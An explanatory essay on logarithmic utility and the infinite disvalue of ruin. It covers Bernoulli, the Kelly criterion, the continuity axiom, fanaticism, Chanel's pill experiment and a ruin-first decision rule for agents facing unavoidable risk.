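# Logarithmic Utility, Infinite Disvalue of Ruin, and Agents That Put Survival Above Everything

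## Logarithmic utility and its value at zero

Under logarithmic utility, equal proportional gains in resources count equally, so a rise from 100 to 200 is worth as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Economists and gamblers have long used it as a model of sensible caution. As resources shrink towards zero, however, the logarithm falls without limit, and at zero it has no finite value. This matters little to someone deciding how much to invest, but a great deal for an agent (a person, firm, computer program or anything else that chooses among options) that counts its own destruction or shutdown as having nothing. Such an agent may put avoiding even the slightest chance of elimination above everything else at stake. Its choices, and whether it can choose at all, depend on how the theory treats ruin, the outcome in which the quantity inside the logarithm is exactly zero.

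### From expected money to expected utility

In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a shipment of cargo that may sink. The oldest rule for pricing a lottery is to multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli rejected that rule in 1738, in a Latin paper published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). His first example is a very poor man with a ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Under the old rule, the ticket is worth 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. Both choices can be right only if the value of a ducat depends on how many its owner already has.

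So Bernoulli gave each outcome a number, its utility, and averaged the utilities in place of the ducats. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, and the theory that grew from his paper tells an agent to pick the option where that average is highest. It leaves open which function turns resources into utility. Bernoulli's own hypothesis was that a small gain adds utility in proportion to the gain and in inverse proportion to what the person already owns:

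du = b · dx / x

Here x is the person's resources and b is a positive constant. Adding up these small steps gives u = b ln x plus a constant. The natural logarithm, ln x, is the power to which e (about 2.718) must be raised to give x. Neither constant affects any choice, so one can write u(x) = ln x.

A man who owns 100 ducats and holds the ticket will end with either 100 or 20,100 ducats. The average of the logarithms of those two amounts is the logarithm of about 1,418, so after subtracting the 100 he already owns, the ticket is worth about 1,318 ducats to him. It is worth about 9,950 to someone who owns a million. If the first man sells the ticket to the second for 9,000 ducats, both are better off.

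Bernoulli also gave a way to avoid logarithms by raising each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The essay *The Geometric Expectation* calls this product the geometric expectation. Its logarithm is the expected logarithm, so the two rank lotteries over positive amounts identically, but the product is easier to read because it is in ducats or dollars. It is the sure amount that an agent with logarithmic utility finds as good as the lottery. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair coin, each holds a prospect worth √(50 × 150), or just under 87 ducats, so the bet is as bad for each of them as a certain loss of about 13 ducats. For a player who starts with 200 ducats, the same stake is as bad as a certain loss of about 6.

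### A slow fall with no bottom

| Resources x | ln x |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 |
| 10⁻⁹ (one billionth) | −20.7 |
| 0 | undefined |

Each tenfold cut in resources lowers utility by about 2.3 units, whether the cut is from a million to a hundred thousand or from a thousandth to a ten-thousandth. For most purposes this is a gentle decline. Utility would reach minus one million only if resources shrank to one divided by a number with more than 434,000 digits, which is far less than the smallest unit of money. But utility has no lower bound, because for any positive number M, resources of e to the power −M give a utility of −M.

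Suppose a lottery gives 1,000,000 almost always, but with probability one in a million it leaves only a billionth of a unit. This small positive amount, left after a disaster that stops short of ruin, is the residual. The lottery's geometric expectation is about 999,965, so the risk of near-total loss lowers it by only 35 units from a million. A second lottery is the same except that the residual is zero. Zero raised to any positive power is zero, and zero times anything is zero, so the geometric expectation drops to 0 and the expected logarithmic utility drops from 13.8 to minus infinity. Both stay there even if the probability of the bad outcome is cut to one in a trillion or the good outcome is raised to any finite amount.

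Expected logarithmic utility is minus infinity if a gamble has any chance of leaving the agent with nothing. An agent who starts with nothing can still value a gamble that always pays something. Bernoulli worked out an example with the St Petersburg game, in which Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays Paul 1 ducat for heads on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, doubling each time. The average payout is infinite, although no reasonable person would pay much to play. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about 6 ducats to Paul if he owns a thousand, and exactly 2 if he owns nothing.

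### What "minus infinity" adds

No power of e equals zero, so ln 0 is not a number. Wakker (2008) writes in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* that the function is not defined at zero, "i.e. it is" minus infinity. These are different claims. If the utility of ruin is undefined, expected utility theory cannot rank any lottery that includes ruin, whereas if it is minus infinity, even a tiny chance of ruin makes a lottery worse than any certain, positive level of wealth.

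*The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2010) shows that a buyer's expected change in log wealth in the St Petersburg game tends to minus infinity as the ticket price approaches the level at which the worst result would bankrupt him. Once bankruptcy has a positive probability, the expectation contains undefined terms, because the logarithm is defined only for positive wealth. Evaluating it then requires three extra rules: ln 0 counts as minus infinity, any positive probability times minus infinity is minus infinity, and zero probability times minus infinity is zero, so that an impossible ruin doesn't affect an option's value. These rules are a natural convention because they extend the curve's trend to its end point. However, they depart from standard expected utility theory, which uses real-valued utilities, and an infinite utility violates its continuity axiom.

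Writing the theory with products makes it easy to miss the added step of setting ln 0 to minus infinity. *The Geometric Expectation* defines its product for all nonnegative values, so a lottery with some chance of zero scores 0, which is finite. But ranking that lottery below every lottery over positive amounts is equivalent to the added step.

On strictly positive resources, the logarithm is an ordinary utility function and needs no convention about its value at zero. Every lottery over finitely many positive amounts has a finite expected logarithm, and trade-offs exist at every level. For example, a 60% chance of a million combined with a 40% chance of a billionth is exactly as good as 1 for certain, because (10⁶)^0.6 × (10⁻⁹)^0.4 = 1. With infinitely many outcomes, the expected logarithm can be −∞ even if none of the outcomes is zero. This happens in a lottery that leaves e^(−2ⁿ) with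 probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, because each outcome contributes −1 to the expected logarithm.

Under logarithmic utility, choices depend on what counts as zero. They don't depend on the unit, because changing from dollars to cents, say, adds the same constant to every logarithm. Bernoulli set zero very low. He counted a person's capacity to earn among his goods, even a beggar's talent for begging, and argued that a man who makes ten ducats a year by begging would hardly take fifty to give it up for good. In this sense everyone owns something "unless he starves to death", so bankruptcy is not ruin. According to Wakker, economists often let zero stand for ruin or starvation, health researchers who study length of life use it for immediate death, and experimenters most commonly use it for whatever the subject has at the start. He advises choosing zero deliberately, so that the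 function behaves in an extreme way where people really do.

### Betting almost everything

A simple bet shows how an agent with this utility function acts when it can get as close to zero as it likes. The usual form of the example takes its name from Kelly (1956), who in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* studied a gambler with inside knowledge of the events he bets on. Suppose that a bet at even money wins with probability p, and that the agent may stake any fraction f of its wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the agent chooses f to maximise

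p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1. The stake is zero when there is no edge (p = 0.5), 98% of wealth at p = 0.99, and 99.8% at p = 0.999. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, give the 98% figure as a warning of how large these bets can be. The bettor holds back a fraction 2(1 − p) of wealth, twice the probability of losing, and so stakes everything only when the win is certain.

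An agent with a million dollars and p = 0.999 does best by keeping back 2,000 dollars, which gives a geometric expectation of about 1,984,000 dollars. If it stakes everything except one cent, the geometric expectation is about 1,962,000 dollars. This is slightly less than the best but still nearly double what the agent started with, so it would gladly take that bet over no bet. Only if it stakes the last cent too does the geometric expectation fall to 0, and the agent then refuses the bet absolutely.

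Bernoulli reached the same result for a coin flip. An agent with fortune a and an even chance of gaining g should risk at most ag/(a + g), which is less than a however large g is. He concluded that anyone who risks his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton". His formula is far more permissive than that remark suggests, since it allows an agent with 100 ducats to stake 99 of them on an even chance of gaining 9,900.

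Investors who know the rule tend to find it reckless. Ziemba and MacLean call the logarithm "the most risky utility function one should ever consider" because its absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′, which measures how strongly an agent dislikes gambles of a fixed size) is only 1/x, which is tiny for anyone with substantial wealth. They cite the investor Mohnish Pabrai, who had an opportunity with an 80% chance of at least doubling his money, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing it all. The stake that maximized expected logarithmic utility was 97.5% of his wealth, but he invested only 10%.

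An extreme case comes from a game that the mathematician Karl Menger devised in 1934 as an argument against unbounded utility functions. If heads first comes up on toss n, the game pays the buyer's current wealth multiplied by e to the power 2ⁿ, minus that wealth, so even the worst result pays more than six times what the buyer owns. The expected logarithm is infinite. Peters points out that the logarithmic rule therefore recommends a ticket at any price that cannot bankrupt the buyer. If the buyer can pay out of the winnings, that means any price below e², or about 7.39, times the buyer's wealth. At 7.38 times wealth, the rule still favours buying, although the buyer has an even chance of ending with less than 1% of their wealth. At exactly e² times wealth, the calculation combines an infinite loss with an infinite gain, and even the added convention gives no answer. An agent following the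 rule will therefore accept a 50% risk of near-ruin for a large enough prize, though this is due as much to the logarithm having no upper limit as to its behaviour near zero.

### Neighbouring utility functions

How special is the logarithm in this respect? It belongs to a family that economists use more than any other, the utilities with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). Relative risk aversion is −x u″/u′, and it measures an agent's dislike of gambles over a given percentage of its wealth. In this family it equals the same coefficient γ at every level of wealth. Scaled so that having 1 unit has utility zero, the functions are

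u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) for γ other than 1, and u(x) = ln x for γ = 1

The logarithm fills the gap at γ = 1 because the first formula converges to it as γ approaches 1 from either side.

| Coefficient γ | u(1,000,000) | u(10⁻⁹) | Limit as x approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (square root) | 1,998 | −2.0 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 29.8 | −8.7 | −10 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 13.8 | −20.7 | minus infinity |
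| 2 | 1.0 | −999,999,999 | minus infinity |

Coefficients of relative risk aversion below 1 give zero wealth a finite utility, and coefficients of 1 and above do not. The square root, which has a coefficient of 1/2, was the first alternative to the logarithm. The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed it in 1728 for the St Petersburg game, where it yields a price of about 2.9 ducats, and Bernoulli thought the similarity to his own theory miraculous. The two functions give similar results for ordinary gambles but differ completely at zero. This difference hardly shows in the Kelly bet, where the agent chooses its stake. On an even-money bet with a 0.999 chance of winning, a square-root agent stakes 99.9998% of its wealth but still keeps something back, because the slope of its utility function becomes infinite at zero even though the value does not. If the agent must either stake everything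 on double or nothing or decline the bet, the square-root agent accepts once the chance of winning exceeds about 71%, while the logarithmic agent, with the convention for ln 0 in place, refuses at any chance short of certainty.

When γ is above 1, an agent refuses some gambles no matter how large the prize, even if the worst outcome is well above zero. In Wakker's example, an agent with γ = 2 prefers 2 dollars for sure to an even chance of 1 dollar or any other sum, however large, because its utility has an upper bound. A logarithmic agent takes that gamble if the prize exceeds 4 dollars.

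Evidence about real people does not settle whether their utility is finite at zero. Wakker reports that macroeconomists commonly use risk-aversion coefficients around 2, while experiments with stakes of up to 200 dollars usually fit coefficients between 0 and 1. Buchholz and Schymura (2010), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, conclude that only an implausibly low degree of risk aversion would keep very unlikely catastrophes from dominating the expected-utility calculation. Wakker also plots the curves for coefficients of 0.9 and 1.1 beside the logarithm, and over moderate amounts they are almost indistinguishable. Choices among moderate gambles can therefore fit a function that is finite at zero and one that is infinite there about equally well, and an analyst who picks the logarithm for convenience also assumes infinite disvalue at zero. For people who need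 the function near zero, Wakker suggests cutting it off at some low level or adding a small positive constant to x before taking the logarithm.

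## Why any chance of ruin outweighs every other stake

Once ln 0 counts as minus infinity, no prize can make up for a chance of ruin. Suppose an agent can have one cent for sure, or a gamble that pays X dollars with probability p and otherwise ends in ruin. The sure cent has a utility of ln 0.01, or about −4.6. The gamble's expected utility is

p ln X + (1 − p) × (−∞)

The first term is finite however large X is, and the second is minus infinity for any p below 1, so the agent takes the cent.

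The sure amount can be far smaller than a cent. Suppose the agent must choose between a guaranteed total fortune of a billionth of a billionth of a cent and a gamble that almost always pays a billion dollars. The gamble's chance of ruin is one divided by a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The agent still takes the guaranteed fortune, even though it is too small to buy anything. Almost anyone would take the gamble without thinking about the risk.

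An agent is ruin-fanatical if it would give up any finite gain to lower its probability of ruin by any amount. Logarithmic utility produces this behaviour as long as at least one option carries no chance of ruin. If every option carries some chance of ruin, they all have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the agent needs another rule to choose between them.

### Where the continuity axiom fails

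The continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory rules out such preferences. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a million, B is 1, and C leaves 10⁻ᵏ. A logarithmic agent is then indifferent between B and the mixture when the chance of A is k/(k + 6).

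| Worst outcome C | Chance of a million that makes the gamble as good as 1 for sure |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 60% |
| 10⁻⁹⁴ | 94% |
| 10⁻⁵⁹⁴ | 99% |
| 10 to the power −5,999,994 | 99.9999% |
| 0 | none |

The agent demands better odds as the residual shrinks, but as long as the residual is positive, some chance of winning below 1 makes the gamble exactly as good as B. When the residual is zero, no chance does. Any chance below 1 leaves some risk of ruin, which makes the gamble worse than B, and a chance of 1 guarantees a million, which is better than B. So continuity holds among positive outcomes and fails for every triple in which the worst outcome is ruin.

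Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, splits the axiom into two requirements. An agent must prefer the gamble to B if the chance of C is low enough, and must prefer B to the gamble if the chance of A is low enough. A ruin-fanatical agent meets the second requirement but not the first. Gustafsson's example is a person who prefers two candy bars (A) to one (B), and one candy bar to sudden death (C), but will not accept any chance of sudden death for a chance of the extra bar.

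Many people sympathise with that person. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the name "anti-continuity judgement" to the intuition that some outcomes are so catastrophic that no chance of a slightly better life justifies risking them. This judgement is hard to reconcile with other reasonable beliefs. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, discuss Larry Temkin's claim that it conflicts with three principles taken together. The first is that a large enough chance of a small improvement can compensate for a risk of a small loss. The second is that "better than" is transitive, and the third is that replacing an outcome in a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery's value unchanged.

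Stefánsson derives much the same conflict without the principle about replacing outcomes. He ranks the outcomes in small steps from best to worst. Suppose the agent will risk dropping one step for a good enough chance of rising one step, and will always accept a slightly worse bad outcome in a gamble if the chance of a bad outcome falls enough. Repeating the second trade takes the agent down the ranking until it is risking the catastrophe for a one-step improvement. To avoid taking that risk, it has to refuse a trade at some step.

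If the bad outcome becomes unlikely enough, a logarithmic agent will let it fall from a cent to a thousandth of a cent, then to a millionth, and so on forever. But it won't accept any chance of zero, however small. This is strange for money, since a millionth of a cent buys no more than zero does. The distinction makes more sense if zero stands for death, but then the tiny positive amounts must stand for something much better than death.

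The intuition about candy bars concerns small improvements, but this agent refuses to risk ruin even for arbitrarily large ones. Stefánsson considers a weaker form of continuity, under which one may risk a catastrophe for a large enough improvement but not for a small one. He suspects that some people would reject even this weaker form, but he finds rejecting it "too extreme". An agent that assigns infinite disvalue to ruin must reject it.

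### Fanaticism about gains and about ruin

In moral philosophy, fanaticism usually concerns possible gains. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defends preferring a tiny probability of an arbitrarily large value to a guarantee of a modest one. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses a wider definition that includes losses, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

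Under Russell's definition, the disaster can get worse as its probability shrinks. Ruin-fanaticism is a much stronger condition, because one fixed disaster must outweigh everything else at every positive probability. An agent whose utilities are finite but have no upper limit is fanatical about gains and still satisfies continuity, because any particular prize stops being worth a given sacrifice once its probability is low enough. The counterpart of ruin among gains is an infinite good, such as the eternal bliss in Pascal's wager, which is worth any finite sacrifice at every positive probability.

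*Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* compares someone who maximises expected value with someone who maximises the geometric expectation of value. The first will accept an almost guaranteed loss for a chance at enormous value, and the second will accept one to avoid a chance of ending up with zero. The essay concludes that the two attitudes are unappealing in symmetrical ways and that neither is better.

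The symmetry is looser than that, because a maximiser of expected value assigns ruin a finite disvalue, whereas a logarithmic agent, which maximises the geometric expectation, assigns it an infinite one. An agent that avoids zero can still chase gains, as the essay itself points out. Suppose someone with 100 dollars can buy a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize. If the ticket costs 1 dollar, a maximiser of expected money buys it once the net prize exceeds 999 dollars, and a logarithmic agent once it exceeds about 2.3 million. If the ticket costs 50 dollars, the logarithmic agent still buys it for a large enough prize, but the number of dollars must have 303 digits. It refuses at any prize only when the ticket costs all 100 dollars. The logarithmic agent is therefore fanatical about both pursuing gains and avoiding ruin, but avoiding ruin takes priority.

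The arguments for gain-seeking fanaticism give this agent little support. According to Wilkinson, anyone who avoids such fanaticism must let their rankings depend on remote events that their choice cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas made a related argument in 2021 from what Russell calls "strange dependence on space and time". But an agent who maximises the geometric expectation already has this problem. *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* notes that they might have to study distant galaxies before deciding something that affects only Earth.

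The same essay uses a gamble to show how large the effect can be. Suppose there is no life beyond Earth, and someone offers a 51% chance of creating a second populated Earth against a 49% chance of destroying this one. A maximiser of expected value must accept, while a maximiser of the geometric expectation refuses, which the essay's author finds more intuitive. But the second person would also refuse at a 99.9999% chance of success, which is much harder to defend. That refusal depends on there being no other inhabited planet, even one the gamble can't affect. If there were another planet equal in value to Earth, success would leave three planets, failure one and refusing two. The geometric expectation would then favour the gamble whenever 3ᵖ exceeds 2, where p is the chance of success, which means any chance above about 63%.

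### Everyday risks

People often accept small risks of death for small pleasures, such as driving to the cinema, eating badly or going white-water rafting. Stefánsson gives the example of someone who drops a £5 note before crossing a street and goes back for it, though a car might kill them on the way. If death were infinitely bad for these people, they would not take such risks.

*Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) recounts an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Most people prefer 5 cents to 2 cents, and 2 cents to death. Expected utility theory implies that they would accept a low enough probability of death to get 5 cents rather than 2. Arrow admitted that this would seem "outrageous at first blush". If preventing a death is worth 5.5 million dollars, a figure the paper takes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the extra 3 cents justify a risk of about one in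 183 million.

Stefánsson replies that people taking such risks does not show that refusing them would be irrational. They may not think about the danger at all. Staying at home also carries some risk of death, so the choice is between a larger and a smaller risk, and the simple comparison with a ruin-free option does not apply. These replies defend the claim that a rational agent could treat death as infinitely bad, but they do little to show that people actually do. Someone who thinks about the traffic and still goes back for the note has accepted a slightly higher probability of death for five pounds, which a ruin-fanatical agent would never do.

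### The price of breaking the axiom

Critics of other departures from expected utility theory often use a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. An agent that violates only the continuity axiom can avoid such a loss. For example, Gustafsson mentions a rule that compares lotteries first by the probabilities of their worst outcomes. This rule satisfies the other standard axioms, and no money pump can lead an agent that follows it to a sure loss.

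He offers a weaker argument instead. Suppose the agent holds a gamble that gives A with probability q and ruin otherwise. A trader offers to replace it with A for certain, for a fixed fee. The agent pays even if q is 0.999999999, although with that probability it would have received A anyway. By raising q, the trader can bring the chance that the agent has paid for nothing arbitrarily close to 1, but never to 1. The fee can also be very large. *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* observes that the outcome the agent settles for need only be barely better than zero.

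Losing money with high probability is not irrational in itself, because most people who insure their houses never make a claim. The same essay points out that someone who buys a tiny chance of an enormous prize is also almost sure to end up worse off, and that people do not call this a money pump because the prize may compensate. The objection to the ruin-fanatical agent must therefore be about the size of the fee. Gustafsson himself objects that an agent with an infinite preference would pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability, "which seems fanatic". But he concedes in a footnote that infinite differences in preference may be what would justify such behaviour. He writes that his argument is compelling for agents that have no rationally permissible infinite differences, so it cannot by itself show that infinite disvalue is irrational.

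### Lehmann's defence of infinite utilities

Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, argues that infinite differences in utility can be rational. He describes a patient who will die within weeks without surgery. Surgery will lead either to a long and happy life or to death on the operating table. If the patient's utilities are finite, the patient should decline surgery below some positive chance of success. Lehmann doesn't object to a patient who sets such a threshold, but he denies that a patient who would choose surgery at any positive chance of success is irrational.

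Lehmann represents this patient by giving the long life an infinite utility, using nonstandard numbers. These extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small quantities that, unlike a bare minus infinity, obey ordinary arithmetic.

Lehmann then responds to Robert Aumann's argument that utilities should have an upper bound. Without one, however small the chance of winning, some prize would be so good that gambling on it, with death as the alternative, would be better than a certain long and happy life. Aumann found that very unreasonable. Lehmann agrees but replies that the argument works only against unbounded utilities. A long and happy life can have infinite utility and also be the best possible outcome, in which case there is no better prize to gamble on.

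Aumann's argument also doesn't apply to the ruin-fanatical agent if death counts as ruin, because then no prize would persuade the agent to risk death. It does apply when the bad outcome is anything short of ruin, because logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so a large enough prize would persuade the agent to gamble.

Lehmann's theory still does not cover ruin aversion. It assigns infinite value to a good outcome, and its main theorem assumes positive utilities. It also keeps the half of the continuity axiom that a ruin-fanatical agent violates. Under this half, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B for some chance of A below certainty. Lehmann does sketch a rule with negative utilities that compares gambles by their worst outcomes and then by the probabilities of those outcomes. He shows that a consistent theory can include infinite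 differences in value, but this does not settle whether ruin is infinitely bad.

### The pill experiment

An experiment on a hypothetical risk of death might seem to show that some people value survival infinitely. In February 1998, Olivier Chanel e-mailed the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics and asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed one and survived would receive €152,450 tax-free (a million francs at the time). Chanel and Chichilnisky report that 33 of the 64 people who replied said they would not take a pill. In January 2009, Chanel put the same question to 57 of the original respondents and 63 new ones, and 77 of the 120 refused.

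If someone who refuses the pill is simply weighing money against the probability of death, they value their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's gross national product in 1998. Published estimates of the value of a life usually lie between $1.7 million and $7 million. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the refusals, since 84% of the original respondents had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. However, the choice was hypothetical, with no real money or pill.

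Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, claim that some subjects would not take a potentially fatal pill for money "regardless of the probability". If so, no finite utility function that increases with money could explain their refusal, because the gamble would be worthwhile at a small enough chance of death. But the experiment, as Chanel and Chichilnisky describe it, tested only one probability and one reward, so it can't show whether someone who refused at one in a billion would also refuse at one in a trillion.

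Strong but finite risk aversion is enough to explain why someone would refuse the pill when the chance of death is one in a billion. Blasco and Chichilnisky show this themselves with an exponential utility function, under which attitudes to a given gamble do not depend on wealth. With suitable coefficients, people who value their lives at between 1.7 and 7 million dollars would be indifferent about taking the pill. A coefficient in this range also works sensibly for small bets, since it makes an even chance of 100 or 200 dollars worth 149.98. Death is not ruin in this model, because it leaves the subject with the reward money rather than nothing.

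Chanel and Chichilnisky think it plausible that refusers concentrated on the frightening outcome and ignored its probability. *The influence of fear in decisions* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2009) reports a similar effect in an earlier experiment, in which 50 students compared hypothetical periods locked alone in a room. Their answers fitted expected utility theory until one of the possible periods was 40 years, when 52% departed from it. In a single answer, neglect of probability can look the same as infinite disvalue, but it depends on what the person attended to and may disappear when they think again.

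Of the 57 people who answered the pill question in both years, 12 switched from yes to no and 3 from no to yes. One of the 3 explained that they took much bigger risks in everyday life for much smaller rewards. Nine of the 15 who switched had become parents or had another child since 1998. One newly married parent of twins refused because they were "fully happy" and wanted nothing more. If the money is worth nothing to someone, any risk of death is too much, even if death is only finitely bad.

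The reward is the best guide to interpreting the refusals. If death had infinite disvalue, no sum would be enough, yet three subjects said the amount was too small, and another would have accepted if close to absolute poverty. Blasco and Chichilnisky's formula fits such answers by giving a weight λ to expected value and the remaining weight to the catastrophe, however improbable it is. Under this formula, someone who values their life at 3 million dollars and gives a weight of 0.9 to expected value would reject 220,000 dollars at every positive probability of death, but would accept any reward above 300,000 dollars if the probability were low enough. This person violates continuity and would refuse the original offer even with a trillion pills, but would accept a large enough reward.

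## What happens when every option carries some chance of ruin

A logarithmic agent has a clear choice as long as one of its options carries no chance of ruin. Such options are rare outside worked examples. Someone who stays indoors to avoid traffic can die in a fire, and a firm that stops trading to avoid losses can still go bankrupt. Even doubt about whether a risk exists makes its probability positive. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that an option is perfectly safe, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it carries a one-in-a-million risk of ruin. The probability of ruin is then one in a hundred million. To bring it down to zero, the agent would have to give the danger a probability of exactly zero, and then no evidence could ever change its mind. *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* warns that if no event has a probability of zero, all real-world lotteries become indistinguishable.

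*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) describes a game in which the player may have no way to rule out ruin. The player starts with a budget and in each round chooses one of several slot machines with unknown odds. The game ends if the budget runs out. Suppose the player starts with 5, each machine either adds 1 to the budget or takes 1 away, and every machine loses at least 10% of the time. Whatever the player chooses, the chance of losing the first five rounds is at least 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If utility is the logarithm of the final budget, every strategy has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the best strategy ranks no higher than always choosing the worst machine.

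### Indifference is not inaction

Any positive chance of ruin makes an option worth minus infinity, so an agent finds certain ruin and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it equally good. If that chance fell to zero, the agent would give up any fortune to have that option.

Doing nothing also carries some chance of ruin, so an agent that assigns infinite disvalue to ruin has no more reason to stay at home than to play Russian roulette. Its choice depends on how it breaks ties. An agent that keeps to its present course unless something else is better will look paralysed, while one that picks at random will look reckless. A computer program that goes through a list and keeps the highest score so far will choose whichever option comes first. If the program subtracts one score from another instead, standard computer arithmetic returns "not a number". An observer could mistake any of these behaviours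 for a preference, but none of them comes from the utility function.

### The ruin-first rule

One way to restore a ranking is to treat ruin as finitely bad and then see how the ranking changes as it gets worse. Let ruin leave a residual ε, the same for every option. If an option has a probability p of ruin and an expected logarithm of m given survival, its value is now

V = p ln ε + (1 − p)m

and the difference in value between options A and B is

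V(A) − V(B) = (p_A − p_B) ln ε + (1 − p_A)m_A − (1 − p_B)m_B

As ε shrinks, ln ε falls without limit and the other terms stay the same. If A has the higher probability of ruin, the difference is negative for all small enough ε, however large m_A is. If the two probabilities are equal, the ln ε term disappears, and A is better exactly when m_A is larger than m_B. The agent should therefore choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin and break ties by the higher expected logarithm given survival. *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* reaches this ruin-first rule by comparing the ratios of geometric expectations, and calls it "a bit hacky but it works".

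When at least one option carries no chance of ruin, the rule gives the same choice as logarithmic utility with ln 0 set to minus infinity. Setting the utility of ruin to the negative of one of Lehmann's infinite numbers also produces the same ranking.

The derivation assumes that ruin is a single outcome. Suppose instead that bankruptcy leaves a residual of ε and death leaves ε². Since ln ε² is 2 ln ε, a chance of death then counts twice as much as an equal chance of bankruptcy, however small ε becomes. The logarithm doesn't determine which residuals to use, so an agent that faces several kinds of ruin must separately judge how they compare.

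### A billion dollars or two

Suppose one gamble carries a 1.0001% chance of ruin and otherwise leaves the agent with a billion dollars, while another carries a 1% chance of ruin and otherwise leaves it with two dollars. An agent following the ruin-first rule takes the second gamble, giving up almost a billion dollars to lower its chance of ruin by one in a million.

With a residual of ε, the billion-dollar gamble is better when

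0.000001 × ln ε + 0.989999 × 20.72 − 0.99 × 0.69 > 0

This holds whenever ln ε is above about −19.8 million, so the order reverses once the residual exceeds roughly e^(−20,000,000), which is one divided by a number with more than 8.6 million digits. If ruin leaves a single cent, the geometric expectation is about $776 million for the billion-dollar gamble and about $1.90 for the two-dollar gamble.

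The ruin-first rule is therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves when its worst outcome leaves it a tiny residual rather than nothing. A smaller residual makes the agent's choices match the rule more often, but no positive residual makes them always match. The agent would still accept a small enough increase in the probability of ruin in exchange for a billion dollars, which the rule forbids.

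### Ties that almost never happen

The rule's tie-breaker applies only when two options have exactly the same probability of ruin. Probabilities that depend on the weather or the age of a machine will almost always differ at some decimal place, so in practice the agent minimises its probability of ruin and hardly ever uses its utility function, logarithmic or not. If its estimates are accurate only to a tenth of a percentage point, an error in them may decide whether it chooses a billion dollars or two dollars.

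An obvious remedy is to treat close probabilities of ruin as equal. Suppose the agent ignores differences smaller than 0.1 percentage points and has three options.

| Option | Chance of ruin | Dollars otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00% | 1,000 |
| Y | 1.06% | 1,000,000 |
| Z | 1.12% | 1,000,000,000 |

The agent prefers Y to X and Z to Y because it treats the chances of ruin in each pair as equal and chooses the larger fortune. But X's chance of ruin is 0.12 points lower than Z's, so it prefers X to Z. These circular preferences expose the agent to a money pump, which the exact rule avoids. Rounding every probability before comparing options removes the circularity, but a negligible difference can still determine the choice if it falls across a rounding boundary.

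### Risks that return

Much of the appeal of putting the avoidance of ruin first comes from the way small risks accumulate when repeated. Someone who takes a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin once has a 99.99% chance of surviving it, but the probability of ruin rises to 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, if they take it 10,000 times, and to over 99% if they take it 50,000 times.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that if a one-off risk of ruin seems reasonable, so does the next one, and anyone who keeps accepting such risks will eventually be ruined with probability 1. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They also argue that because ruin lasts forever, its total harm over all future time is infinite, so no finite gain can balance even a small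 chance of it.

Repetition is a good reason to judge a habit by its total risk, but it does not make any single exposure more dangerous. An agent that considers ruin only finitely bad also has a strong reason to avoid a series of gambles with a 63% chance of it, so avoiding them does not require infinite disvalue. Endless repetition makes ruin certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. If the risk starts at one in 10,000 and halves each time, the total over endless repetitions stays below one in 5,000. In the slot-machine game, ruin becomes less likely as the budget grows, so a player who starts with 5 and always uses a machine that wins 60% of the time has only about a 13% chance of ever going broke, even if the game never ends.

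Unavoidable risks are a problem for the argument from permanence. If a civilisation faces an unavoidable one-in-10,000 risk of extinction every year, it can expect to last about 10,000 years. Destroying it today would take away those 10,000 years, an enormous but finite loss. The expected loss of time could be infinite only if the yearly risk got arbitrarily close to zero.

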